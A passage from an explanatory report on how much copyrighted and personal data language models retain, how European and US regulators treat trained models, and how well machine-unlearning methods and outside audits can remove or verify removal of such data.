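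The results vary widely between books. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the larger models tested, had memorized about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96.3%. The next table compares that book with *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its model training. It uses a stricter threshold of 1%, or one try in a hundred.

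| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

The researchers also prompted Llama 3.1 70B with "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first few tokens of *Harry Potter*. A short program fed the model's output back to it and supplied the chapter headings, and the model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book.

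So the same weights can be a copy of one book and not of another. Under the Munich court's reasoning, J. K. Rowling would have a strong claim that Llama 3.1 70B reproduces her novel, while Kadrey would have almost none for *Sandman Slim*, although Meta trained on both. An average across books would be of little use in judging either claim. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are poorly suited to such claims because each owner would need separate evidence for each book and each model. The *Bartz* class avoided this difficulty because its claim was about downloading, and Anthropic had downloaded every book on the list.

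A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts but nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A developer's report that testers could not extract a text therefore shows little unless it includes how hard they tried.

American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and have done so with bootleg DVDs. In principle, they could do the same to a model that contains *Harry Potter*, unless fair use protects it. But if Meta deleted its own copy of Llama 3.1 70B and stopped distributing the model, the copies others have downloaded would remain. The model was downloaded 105,029 times from one site in May 2025 alone, and the researchers conservatively estimate a million or more downloads since its release. Destroying a general-purpose model over a handful of books would also be disproportionate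 if engineers could remove only the memorized text.

### When a model counts as anonymous

Whether European privacy law applies to a model also depends on what someone can get out of it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, not anonymous information. In 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is responsible for making sure national authorities apply the GDPR consistently, whether a trained model counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it depends on the model.

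The board wrote that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both of anyone extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and of anyone obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and the available technology. Some models can't qualify as anonymous, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice.

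The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", so the vendor in the benefits-office example could not meet the standard by showing that its new model reveals almost nothing on average. If the model could reproduce one claimant's file, it would not be anonymous, even if it retained nothing from the other 999. The vendor would also have to document its testing, because the board told authorities not to accept an unsupported claim of anonymity.

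The opinion sets out three scenarios for what happens to the model if the vendor had no lawful basis for training on the files.

In the first, the model still contains claimants' data and the vendor keeps using it. The original breach may make the later use unlawful too, but not automatically. Many companies justify their use of data by a "legitimate interest", which they must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. When the authority reviews that balance, it should count the unlawful training against the vendor.

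In the second scenario, the vendor passes the same model to another organisation, such as a housing association. The association is responsible for its own use and should have checked where the model came from. How thorough that check should be depends on the risk to the people whose data is involved. If a court or regulator has already found a breach, the association would struggle to claim it didn't know. The EU's AI Act requires a provider of a high-risk AI system to declare that the system complies with data protection law, but the board doesn't treat that declaration as conclusive.

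The third scenario is the most favorable to the vendor. If the vendor makes the model truly anonymous before anyone deploys it, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the earlier breach should not affect that use. The GDPR would still protect new personal data that customers type in.

This is nearly the reverse of the FTC's approach. A model that guesses ages from faces might hold no recoverable photographs. Its owner could probably keep running it under the third scenario, but the Everalbum order would have required its destruction if it was developed even partly from the users' data. The laundering objection in *Position* applies directly to the third scenario. The best defence of the board's view is that privacy law protects people, and a model that can reveal nothing about them no longer threatens their privacy. This defence works reasonably well for a general language model,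 but less well for the vendor's specialised benefits product, which would get most of its value from the claimants' files.

The board says authorities can act against the original training even in the third scenario. For example, they can impose a fine, temporarily limit processing, or order the company to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. Where partial erasure is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, if that is proportionate. They may also consider whether the company could retrain the model instead. The board doesn't explain how an order to erase an anonymous model would fit with its statement that the earlier breach should not affect the model's use. National law can add to these powers, and the board cites an Italian rule that forbids the use of data processed in breach of data protection law.

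This leaves much to the judgment of individual authorities. At a webinar in April 2025, the EDPB (2025) said that it was working on guidelines on web scraping and on how the AI Act fits with data protection law, and that it had a task force on enforcement against generative AI. The opinion gives developers a strong reason to remove personal data from a finished model, since success could turn the first scenario into the third. The measures it suggests include letting people report that a model has repeated their data, so that the developer can reproduce the problem and try to fix it with unlearning techniques.

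## Experiments in making a trained model forget

The surest way to remove someone's data from a model is to train the model again without that data. Computer scientists call this exact unlearning, a term that also covers methods that retrain only part of the model. Full retraining is far too expensive to repeat for every deletion request, so most research on unlearning is about cheaper methods.

### Retraining one part at a time

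Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduced the computation needed for retraining by planning for it in advance. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), splits the training data into separate parts and trains a sub-model on each. The sub-models label a picture by voting. When someone asks for her data to be deleted, the company removes it from the part that held it and retrains only that part's sub-model. The other sub-models don't need retraining because they never used her data.

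With 20 equal parts, one deletion means retraining on 5% of the data. The saving shrinks as requests build up. Suppose 20 people ask, their records are spread at random, and the company handles all the requests together. Any given part has a 0.95²⁰ chance, or about 36%, of containing none of the records. The average number of parts to retrain is therefore

20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 12.8

which is about 64% of the data. With 60 requests it is about 19 parts out of 20. This fits the finding by Bourtoule and colleagues that splitting the data saves time only while there are fewer than three requests per part.

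Engineers can save more time by adding the data in each part slice by slice and storing a copy of the weights before each new slice. If the record to be deleted was in slice 40 of 50, they go back to the copy from just before slice 40 and retrain on the last eleven slices without it. They must also delete the later copies, which were trained with the record.

In tests with 20 parts of 50 slices each, the method handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points because each sub-model had less data to learn from. Starting the sub-models from one already trained on other pictures reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but this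 helps only if the starting model was never trained on the data being deleted.

In return, the company gets a strong guarantee. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so two runs on the same files produce different weights. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore require that unlearning produce each possible model with the same probability as training without the record would. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) confirms that SISA meets this standard exactly, as long as people don't base their deletion requests on the models the company has released.

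But a company has to adopt SISA before it starts training. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can apply such a method to an already trained model like Llama 3 405B, and that it would be very expensive at that size anyway. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) proposes a form of exact deletion for language models with billions of weights. The vendor in the benefits-office example trained its model in the ordinary way, so it would have to retrain it from scratch.

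### Coming close to a retrained model

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights and accepts some difference from what retraining would have produced. Its formal standard limits that difference with two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). For every set S of possible models,

P(unlearning gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retraining gives a model in S) + δ

and the same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped.

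Suppose two in every 100 retraining runs produce a model that correctly guesses a claimant's illness. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.00001, at most about 2.2 in every 100 unlearning runs may do so. Raising ε to 3 raises the limit to about 40 in 100, which is hardly any protection. If both ε and δ are zero, the standard is the same as for exact unlearning.

Researchers can prove such limits for some simpler models, such as those that sort pictures into categories. Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all of these methods come from work on such models and don't carry over easily to generative AI. Methods for language models generally have no proven ε, so their developers have to test the result.

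Gradient ascent, the most direct of these methods, is training in reverse. It changes the minus sign in the rule for updating weights to a plus, so each pass over the unwanted text makes the model less likely to produce that text. This has no natural stopping point and soon damages the model's other abilities, so engineers usually combine it with ordinary training on text the model should keep. This combination is called gradient difference.

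Another common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next as it processes text. RMU trains some layers to produce activations that point in a random direction when the text concerns the unwanted subject, which leaves later layers without useful input. It also trains those layers to keep their activations for other text mostly unchanged.

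### The Harry Potter experiment

In the best-known attempt at approximate unlearning, *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama 2 7B, a small chat model, forget the Harry Potter books. Meta had used more than 184,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to train the model, and the unlearning procedure took about one.

Gradient ascent gave poor results because a novel is mostly ordinary English. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", penalising the model for predicting "Harry" damages its grasp of "my name is" and does little to make it forget the books. Where the model is almost certain that Harry's best friends are Ron and Hermione, lowering the probability of "Ron" mainly raises that of "Hermione".

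Eldan and Russinovich wanted a bland replacement for each token instead, meaning whatever a model that had never been trained on the books would have predicted. They estimated this partly by training a copy of the model even more heavily on the books. Tokens that scored higher in the copy than in the original were probably specific to Harry Potter, so the researchers marked them down:

generic score = original score − 5 × (rise in score, if any)

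If "Ron" scores 10 in the original and 12 in the copy, its generic score is zero, so a word like "her" that scores 8 in both will outscore it.

This didn't work where the original model already gave the answer such a high probability that more training didn't change it. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and phrases peculiar to the books, with a substitute for each. Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy" and Quidditch became "Skyball". They then ran the original model on the altered text to get its predictions. Combining the two estimates gave them a generic next token for nearly every position in the books, and they needed about 150 steps to train the model to predict those tokens after the real text.

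The new model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". The researchers used 300 prompts to compute a familiarity score, which counts answers that reveal knowledge of the books and gives extra weight to explicit ones. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell only from 57.7% to 55.7%.

The model still revealed some knowledge of the Harry Potter books. It could supply "Mudblood" as the wizards' insult for people with non-magical parents, and it put Hogwarts on a list of fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledged that their prompts might miss what a more determined attacker would find, and they published the weights so that others could look for more.

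*The Boy Who Survived* (2024) soon argued that removing Harry Potter from a model is harder than had been reported. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) shows that a model trained to forget Harry Potter still explained who he, Dumbledore and Snape were when asked in Russian.

A model's apparent ignorance is weak evidence that it has forgotten something. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) used prompts and filters to make an ordinary Llama 2 model appear ignorant without changing its weights. When a prompt mentioned Hagrid's love of magical creatures, the model replied, "I don't think I've ever heard of that before".

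### Removed or only hidden

Researchers now commonly test unlearning with a relearning attack. They briefly train the unlearned model on some of the material it is supposed to have forgotten, then measure how much it recovers.

Most established methods still fail this test in 2026. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) applied it to negative preference optimization (NPO), a relative of gradient ascent that treats the unwanted text as an example of a bad answer. After unlearning, the model correctly answered about 26% of multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology, close to guessing among four options. After relearning on 60 examples, it answered 63% correctly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested RMU on Llama 3.1 8B with a similar attack, and accuracy on the forgotten material rose by 27 percentage points. Some other models in that study resisted the attack,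 but only because their general abilities had already collapsed.

A good score before the attack doesn't guarantee a good score after it, either. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that beat seven others at making a model forget facts about invented authors while keeping the rest, but its results worsened after one more training pass over the same facts.

Some newer methods resist relearning better. The method in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* kept accuracy down to 36% after the same 60 examples. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports slower recovery than with gradient ascent or NPO, though faster than in a retrained model. The most encouraging result is in *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), where a modified form of NPO stayed close to a model never trained on the data, even after relearning on a tenth of it. A stronger attack might undo more of the forgetting,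 and it would be premature to rely on any of these methods for a real deletion order. A 2026 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, puts most gradient-based methods in its weakest category, "behavioral suppression", where the model stops giving the information in normal use but the weights may still hold it.

Relearning attacks are imperfect evidence because training a model on the missing material might simply teach it that material again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events. Knowing that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, for example, doesn't help to date an unrelated event. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn 785 facts, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157. If the retrained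 model can answer the 157 questions again, the answers must have remained in its weights after unlearning.

Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. For all three, when unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact, retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining.

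They also checked that the test worked. A model that had never been taught a set of random birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after retraining on the rest, so retraining on some birthdays revealed little about the others. They then built a model that was bound to retain the information after unlearning. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it "unlearn" them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

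Unlearning worked better when Deeb and Roger had added the birthdays to a finished model through further training. Two of the three methods then kept recovery below 35%. The vendor would have added the claimants' files to its specialised benefits product in the same way, so perhaps the files would be easier to remove than material from the original training. But this result comes from a single dataset, and the third method, RMU, did badly even there.

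A test that involves no retraining is less encouraging. Companies often compress models to run them on cheaper hardware. The usual technique, quantization, rounds every weight to one of a small number of values (16 if each weight is stored in four bits). In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) quantized models that had learned the Harry Potter books through further training and then unlearned them. The next table shows how closely three models' continuations of passages from the books matched the original text, with 100 being a perfect match. The unlearning method was gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other text.

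| Model | Before compression | After 4-bit compression |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the books | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Trained on the books, then unlearned | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the books | 14.3 | 13.6 |

Before compression, the unlearned model looks like one that was never trained on the books, but after compression it performs almost as it did before unlearning. Compression rounds the model's weights, which can't add knowledge of the books, so the text must still have been recoverable from the weights. Across all the methods that protected the model's other abilities, the models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before compression and 83% after.

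Rounding a model's weights can restore what it unlearned because engineers make only very small changes to the weights when unlearning, to avoid harming the rest of the model, and rounding erases these changes. If the largest weight is 200, four-bit rounding uses steps of 25 and turns every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 into zero, including one that unlearning moved from 5 to 7. Eight-bit rounding uses steps of about 1.6, so 5 and 7 round to different values, and Zhang and colleagues found little recovery with it. They could prevent most of the recovery at four bits by making larger changes to the most relevant parts of the model. But the results depended heavily on the settings, and in one version the model's score on a trivia test fell to zero.

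### Starting again from an unlearned model

If small changes to the old weights are the problem, an obvious remedy is to abandon those weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a small language model trained on equal amounts of English and Korean. The researchers trained a second model on the English alone, as an example of perfect unlearning, and then trained the bilingual model to imitate it until their outputs were almost indistinguishable.

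The bilingual model appeared from its outputs to have forgotten Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. They also trained a new model, with random starting weights, to imitate the same English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers even though one has kept far more of what it was supposed to lose, and tests of ordinary outputs would not reveal the difference.

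Unlearning is needed only when there is no perfect model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues first applied ordinary methods such as gradient difference and RMU, then trained a fresh model on the outputs of the unlearned one. This distillation step made the unwanted skills much harder to relearn.

It also costs a lot, since the fresh model needs training from scratch. The researchers' cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it, then repairs the damage by distillation:

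damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. A larger α means the repair takes more training and the lost skill is harder to relearn. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computing power. At that rate, removing knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama 2 7B would take at least 110,000 GPU-hours, while Eldan and Russinovich needed one GPU-hour to hide it.

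Those results come from very small models. On Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google, UNDO made knowledge about biological and cyber weapons harder to relearn, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by almost 5%, and rival methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. A large developer could fairly easily test whether more training helps, particularly if it already planned to distil its model into a cheaper one.

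UNDO is also difficult to use for complying with a deletion order, because it is meant to remove abilities, such as reading Korean, and the text used for distillation can include the unwanted material. In the experiments, the fresh model processed Korean text while it learned to imitate a model that could not understand it. A vendor that did this with the claimants' files would be using them again. The vendor could leave the files out, but the new model would still be derived from the unlawful one, and an order against anything that originated "in whole or in part" from the files would probably cover it.

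### When suppression is enough

*The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, a 2026 position paper, objects to using the term loosely for language models. Bogen and colleagues had already argued that it covers two different goals. Removal concerns the data that went into a model, suppression concerns its outputs, and achieving one does not achieve the other.

The experiments above show suppression without removal. The Spiderman example suggested that the reverse could also happen, and it has with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data therefore contained no unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw him because some of the licensed pictures were people's own photographs from places like Disney World.

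The two goals can conflict. A filter that blocks any mention of a claimant has to contain her name, so the company must keep some of the data she wanted it to delete.

Bogen and colleagues point out that suppression is sometimes all the law requires. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that when someone invoked the right to be forgotten, Google had to remove the links from the EU versions of its search engine. It also had to prevent or at least "seriously discourage" European users from finding them by searching for the person's name. It did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. By analogy, a court might accept an imperfect filter on a chatbot if the developer had made a reasonable effort and the information was hard to extract.

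That seems right when the harm comes from people seeing the output. But Bogen and colleagues say that suppression may be irrelevant to someone whose complaint is that a company used her data without consent. They add that the model's ability to guess things about her may not matter either, if the guesses are based on data that others agreed to share.

The rulings on what a model contains fall somewhere in between. A filter would not satisfy the Munich court, but approximate unlearning might, if nobody could get the lyrics out again. That may depend on whether the court counts retraining and compression as ways of getting them out. The European Data Protection Board's test for anonymity probably counts such methods. Anyone can compress published weights or retrain them on a few hundred examples, so a published model that had only been through gradient ascent would probably fail the test. A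 model kept on the company's servers has a better chance because outsiders can only send it prompts, though the company could still run the same attacks itself.

The FTC's orders allow the least use of these methods. Everalbum could not have complied by adding a filter or adjusting the weights, though it was free to train a new model without the users' photos.

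## Whether an outsider can verify that a model has forgotten

Unlearning verification is a test or proof that lets someone other than a model's owner check whether the owner removed certain data. The experiments in the previous section don't fully meet this definition because the researchers worked on their own models. They knew what data had gone into them, and several could compare the result with a model trained without the data to be removed. The auditor who visits the vendor in the benefits-office example has no such model, and she has to allow that the vendor may have done nothing.

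*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model's weights alone can't prove to an outsider that data was deleted, because different datasets can produce the same model.

### Different data, same model

A model that stores only the average of its training data has a single weight of 4 after training on the numbers 2, 4 and 6. If the person who supplied the 4 asks for its deletion and the owner retrains on 2 and 6, the weight is still 4, so an auditor who sees it can't tell whether the owner retrained the model or ignored the request. A changed weight doesn't prove that the owner deleted the data either. If the person who supplied the 6 asks for its deletion and the weight drops to 3, the owner may have retrained on 2 and 4, but may also have kept the 6 and retrained on 0, 3 and 6.

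Two different datasets can, in principle, produce nearly the same weights, even in a model with billions of them, because training relies on averages. At each step the software usually takes a batch of examples, works out how each one would move the weights, and applies the average. Two batches with no example in common can have nearly the same average. Thudi and colleagues proved that if the batches are large enough and come from the same source, one dataset can reproduce the training steps of another to within any tolerance above zero. They tested this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. Batches that left out a particular picture produced weights within about a millionth of those from the original batches.

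In principle, a model's owner could forge a training log, which lists the data and the weights at each step, by listing data other than what it used. In practice the danger looks smaller. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that existing forged logs are easy to detect, because their errors are often several orders of magnitude larger than the differences that arise when the same calculation runs on different hardware. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that suitable substitute data are extremely unlikely to turn up by chance, so a forger would have to construct them deliberately. It is still unknown whether better forgeries are possible.

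The result by Thudi and colleagues concerns proving that a model has forgotten data, but an auditor can still use the model's weights to show that a deletion failed. If the auditor briefly retrains the vendor's model on some claimants' files and the model then reproduces the other claimants' files, this is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Whether the person who supplied the 4 has lost anything depends on her objection. The model is exactly the one that a perfect deletion would have produced, so she has no reason to complain about what it reveals. She can still object that the owner used her number without permission, because the unchanged weight doesn't alter what the owner did.

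The formal definition of exact unlearning also concerns what the owner did, since it requires a procedure that produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining would. Nobody can work out those probabilities from a single set of weights, just as nobody can tell from one winning number whether a lottery was fair, so verification requires observing the procedure itself. Thudi and colleagues likewise conclude that the only claim about unlearning an owner can have audited is that it used a particular algorithm, one designed for outside scrutiny.

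### Marking the data in advance

A user can learn something about the deletion procedure without seeing any weights if she prepares before training begins. *Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022) proposes that she change four pixels in some of her pictures and give those pictures a label of her choice, such as "ship". A model trained on them learns to label any picture with that change "ship". After the company says it has deleted her data, she submits new pictures with the same change and counts how often the model labels them "ship". She needs only the model's outputs, but she has to query it anonymously so that the company can't treat her differently.

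One answer proves little, because the mark sometimes fails and a model that never trained on it sometimes says "ship" anyway. She therefore runs a hypothesis test. If each marked picture triggers the label with probability r, then

chance of exactly k hits in n queries = (n choose k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k)

Suppose the mark works 10% of the time after a real deletion and 90% of the time without one. She sends ten pictures and accuses the company if she gets five or more hits. Summing the formula from five to ten hits with r = 0.1 gives a false alarm rate of about 0.16%. Summing it from zero to four hits with r = 0.9 gives about a 0.015% chance that she misses a violation.

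Sommer and colleagues measured similar rates. They tested six collections of pictures and news texts, with one user in twenty marking half of her data. The mark worked between 75% and almost 100% of the time when the model had trained on it, and between 0.1% and 26% of the time when it hadn't. The models' ordinary accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. Security software that removes such marks weakened them, and in the worst case their success rate fell from 96% to 59% on one set of pictures, but 30 queries were still enough for a reliable test.

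These rates are averages, and the test worked less well for some users. With 30 queries and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the averages imply that the test would miss fewer than one violation in a billion, but for a single user it missed as many as 8%. Some users whose data was not in the model also got many hits, probably because someone else had chosen a similar mark, so these users would have wrongly accused the company. Pooling the results of three users cut the missed violations to 0.04% or less.

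The more serious problem is that the disappearance of a mark shows only that the model has lost the marked pictures, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SMS*. If the company retrains from scratch without the user's folder, the model loses the marked and genuine pictures together, so the test is good evidence about both. With approximate unlearning, the model loses the marked pictures much faster than the genuine ones, so the mark can vanish while the genuine pictures still influence the model. Wang and colleagues instead put an identifying pattern into the genuine pictures and leave the labels unchanged. This works only if the company trains the model in a special way, and Wang and colleagues assume that it does so honestly.

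Someone also has to plant the marks before training, and OkCupid's users had no reason to do that in 2014. But Sommer and colleagues suggest that the FTC recruit volunteers to upload marked pictures to a face-recognition company such as Clearview AI, ask for their deletion and then run the test. Even then, the test would cover only the model the company offers to customers. Sommer and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to ensure that a company keeps no copy of the files.

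### Guessing what was in the training data

Membership inference is a way to guess whether a record was in a model's training data, and it needs no preparation. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on than about new ones, so a tester submits the record and looks at the model's confidence. The simplest version requires the record and access to the model's confidence scores.

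Sommer and colleagues compared this with their marks. Both tests in the next table used 30 queries and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The percentages are the share of violations each test missed.

| Training data | Marked data, one user | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 2.1% | 99.8% |
| Small photos (CIFAR10) | 3.8% | 94.9% |
| Large photos (ImageNet) | 0.04% | 95.1% |
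| News articles (AG News) | 8.1% | 98.1% |
| Newsgroup posts (20News) | 7.0% | 71.5% |

Membership inference catches more violations if the tester accepts more false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 10%, it missed about 16% of violations on the small photos and 85% on the digits. Suppose a regulator tests 100 companies, ten of which ignored a deletion request, and her test has the error rates measured on the small photos. At a 10% false alarm rate, she would catch about eight of the ten but wrongly accuse about nine honest companies. If she lowered the rate to 0.1%, she would accuse almost no honest company, but she would have a 59% chance of catching none of the violators.

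The digits are the hardest case because that model was nearly as accurate on new pictures (99.0%) as on the ones it was trained on (99.8%). When a model generalises this well, the test has little to detect, even if the model's owner ignored every deletion request. Wang and colleagues add that the guesses are rough because training data often resembles data from elsewhere, and that a user who wants better guesses has to imitate the company's training herself.

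More elaborate versions do better. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) tested one called LiRA on image models from which individual pictures had been removed. It recognised between 79% and 92% of the genuine deletions, depending on the pictures and the unlearning method, so it would wrongly reject some companies that had done what they promised. The paper also shows that an unchanged model can pass tests of its outputs.

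So a positive result from membership inference is a reason to investigate, but a negative result is weak evidence of deletion. That evidence can be even weaker if the company chooses its own tests. In their survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) found no standard framework for verification and cited work in which a model passes one criterion and fails another. They warned that a company could publish only the results that suit it.

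*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) reports tests of eleven unlearning methods on language models of three sizes. No method achieved all four aims: forgetting the data, keeping the model useful, resisting membership inference and leaving clear evidence for an auditor. The last two conflict, because a visible trace on exactly the deleted records lets an auditor confirm that something happened to them but may also let a stranger find out whose records they were. The paper proposes adding the trace deliberately and making it visible to auditors with internal access but not to ordinary users. This seems to achieve what the paper intends, but a trace that the developer adds on purpose is probably better evidence that the developer processed the right records than that the model forgot them.

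### Looking inside the model

Zhou and colleagues propose examining the activations, the lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers. Their auditor runs the deleted pictures through both the original model and the supposedly unlearned one, using software that records the activations. She doesn't need the weights or the training logs.

For each deleted picture, the check measures four differences between the old model and the new one:

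- which numbers in the list are the largest
- how far the list as a whole has changed direction
- whether the pictures with the most similar lists are still the same ones
- whether the picture's list is still as close to those of other pictures of its kind

Any update to a model shifts its activations somewhat. The auditor therefore takes the same measurements on an equal number of pictures that the company was entitled to keep, and counts only the extra change in the deleted ones. To find out how much extra change could arise by chance, the software repeatedly shuffles which pictures count as deleted. The company passes if at least two of the four differences are larger than the shuffling normally produces.

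The check was right 98.9% of the time on average when the company had to remove a whole category of pictures, or everything showing one person, and 94.9% of the time when it had to remove individual pictures. When Zhou and colleagues removed the wrong pictures and then audited the ones that should have been removed, the check correctly rejected the result in about 94% of cases or more. They tested it only on image classifiers, using two standard collections of small photos, one collection of celebrity faces and seven model designs, and left generative models, such as chatbots, to future work.

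These results are good, but less useful for a deletion order than they look. In the main tests on individual pictures, each request covered a tenth of the training data. The claimants' 1,000 files would be a far smaller share of a general language model's training data, and presumably much harder to detect. The check also often misses partial compliance. When the researchers removed only three quarters of the pictures in a request, the model still passed 65% of the time if the request was for individual pictures, and 84% of the time if it was for whole categories.

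Zhou and colleagues score the check as correct when it accepts a model on which they ran one of their unlearning methods, four of which are approximate. The accuracy therefore measures how well the check recognises that someone ran such a method on the right pictures. It doesn't measure whether a relearning attack could bring the information back.

An auditor needs the original model, which a deletion order may require the company to destroy. She also has to trust that the model she examines is the one customers use.

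### Proving that a procedure ran

Thudi and colleagues suggested verifiable computation, in which a company proves mathematically that it ran a particular program. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues built such a system in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2025).

The company and its users first agree on a program for training and another for unlearning. The company then publishes fingerprints of its training data, its list of deleted records and its model. Each fingerprint is a short number computed from the contents, and nobody can feasibly find different contents with the same fingerprint. Whenever the company updates the model, it publishes a proof that the agreed program, run on the data behind the old fingerprints, produced the model behind the new fingerprint. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data or the model.

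When a user asks for deletion, the company has to prove that it ran the unlearning program and that her record is on the deleted list and not in the training data. The deleted list can only grow, and every later proof shows that no record on it is in the training data, so the company can't put her record back. Users can check the proofs themselves or leave that to an auditor.

Proving the computation comes much closer to letting an outsider watch it happen, but it is extremely slow. Proving the training of a simple linear model on 100 records of ten numbers each took about four and a half minutes on a large server. Proving the removal of ten of those records by retraining took five minutes. For a neural network with four neurons in its hidden layer, proving the training took 24 minutes and checking the proof took nearly seven. That network has roughly 50 weights, while Llama 3.1 70B has 70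 billion. Faster systems are appearing, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds defences against forged substitutes, but the computation required would have to fall enormously before a vendor could prove the training of a large language model.

Special processors that sign a statement about which program they ran could do the job faster, but the auditor would have to trust the manufacturer. Eisenhofer and colleagues also raise concerns about limited memory, leaks and difficulties with the chips used for AI.

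A valid proof shows that a company ran an unlearning program correctly, but not that the program works. One of the three unlearning methods that Eisenhofer and colleagues tested is essentially gradient ascent. Its proof of unlearning was the fastest of the three, at 53 seconds, compared with five minutes for retraining. A company could therefore prove that it had run gradient ascent correctly, and the unwanted text might still come back after compression or a little retraining. Eisenhofer and colleagues compare choosing the program to choosing a secure cipher for an encrypted connection, where a bad choice undermines everything that relies on it.

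The proof also covers only what the company declared. If the company secretly trained a second model on the same files, every proof about the declared model would still be valid. The system doesn't show which model answers customers' questions either, and Eisenhofer and colleagues treat the secure erasure of stored files as a separate problem. The system identifies a record by its contents and the user who supplied it, so if a friend uploaded the same photo as the person requesting deletion, the friend's copy counts as a different record and stays.

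### What an auditor could certify today

If the vendor gives the auditor everything she asks for (the weights, training files, logs, computers and interviews with staff), the claims she can honestly sign depend mostly on what the vendor did.

If the vendor retrained the model from scratch, an outside auditor can certify a good deal. She can search the new training set for the claimants' 1,000 files and near copies of them, then take a fingerprint of the set. She can confirm that training began from random weights, since an older model used as the starting point might carry over the claimants' data. She can also recompute some of the logged training steps to compare the results, and check that the model on the vendor's servers has the same fingerprint as the one training produced.

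Recomputing a few steps is not enough, though. Suppose training took a million steps, and 100 of them secretly used the claimants' files. If she recomputes 1,000 steps at random, she has about a 10% chance of including at least one of those 100. For a 95% chance, she needs to recompute nearly 30,000 steps, or about 3% of the run. That is expensive for a large model but not absurd. On present evidence, a step with false data would stand out from ordinary hardware error.

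If the vendor used approximate unlearning, an outside auditor can certify that it ran a named method on the right files, but she can't certify that the information is gone. She can also list the attacks she tried, such as compressing the model or retraining it on some of the files, and report that they recovered nothing. She should say how many files she used for retraining and how long her prompts were.

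In both cases her certificate covers the files, computers and models that she saw. She can state that staff told her there were no others and that she found no sign of any in the logs. The certificate would still be far more informative than the single sentence in Paravision's report.

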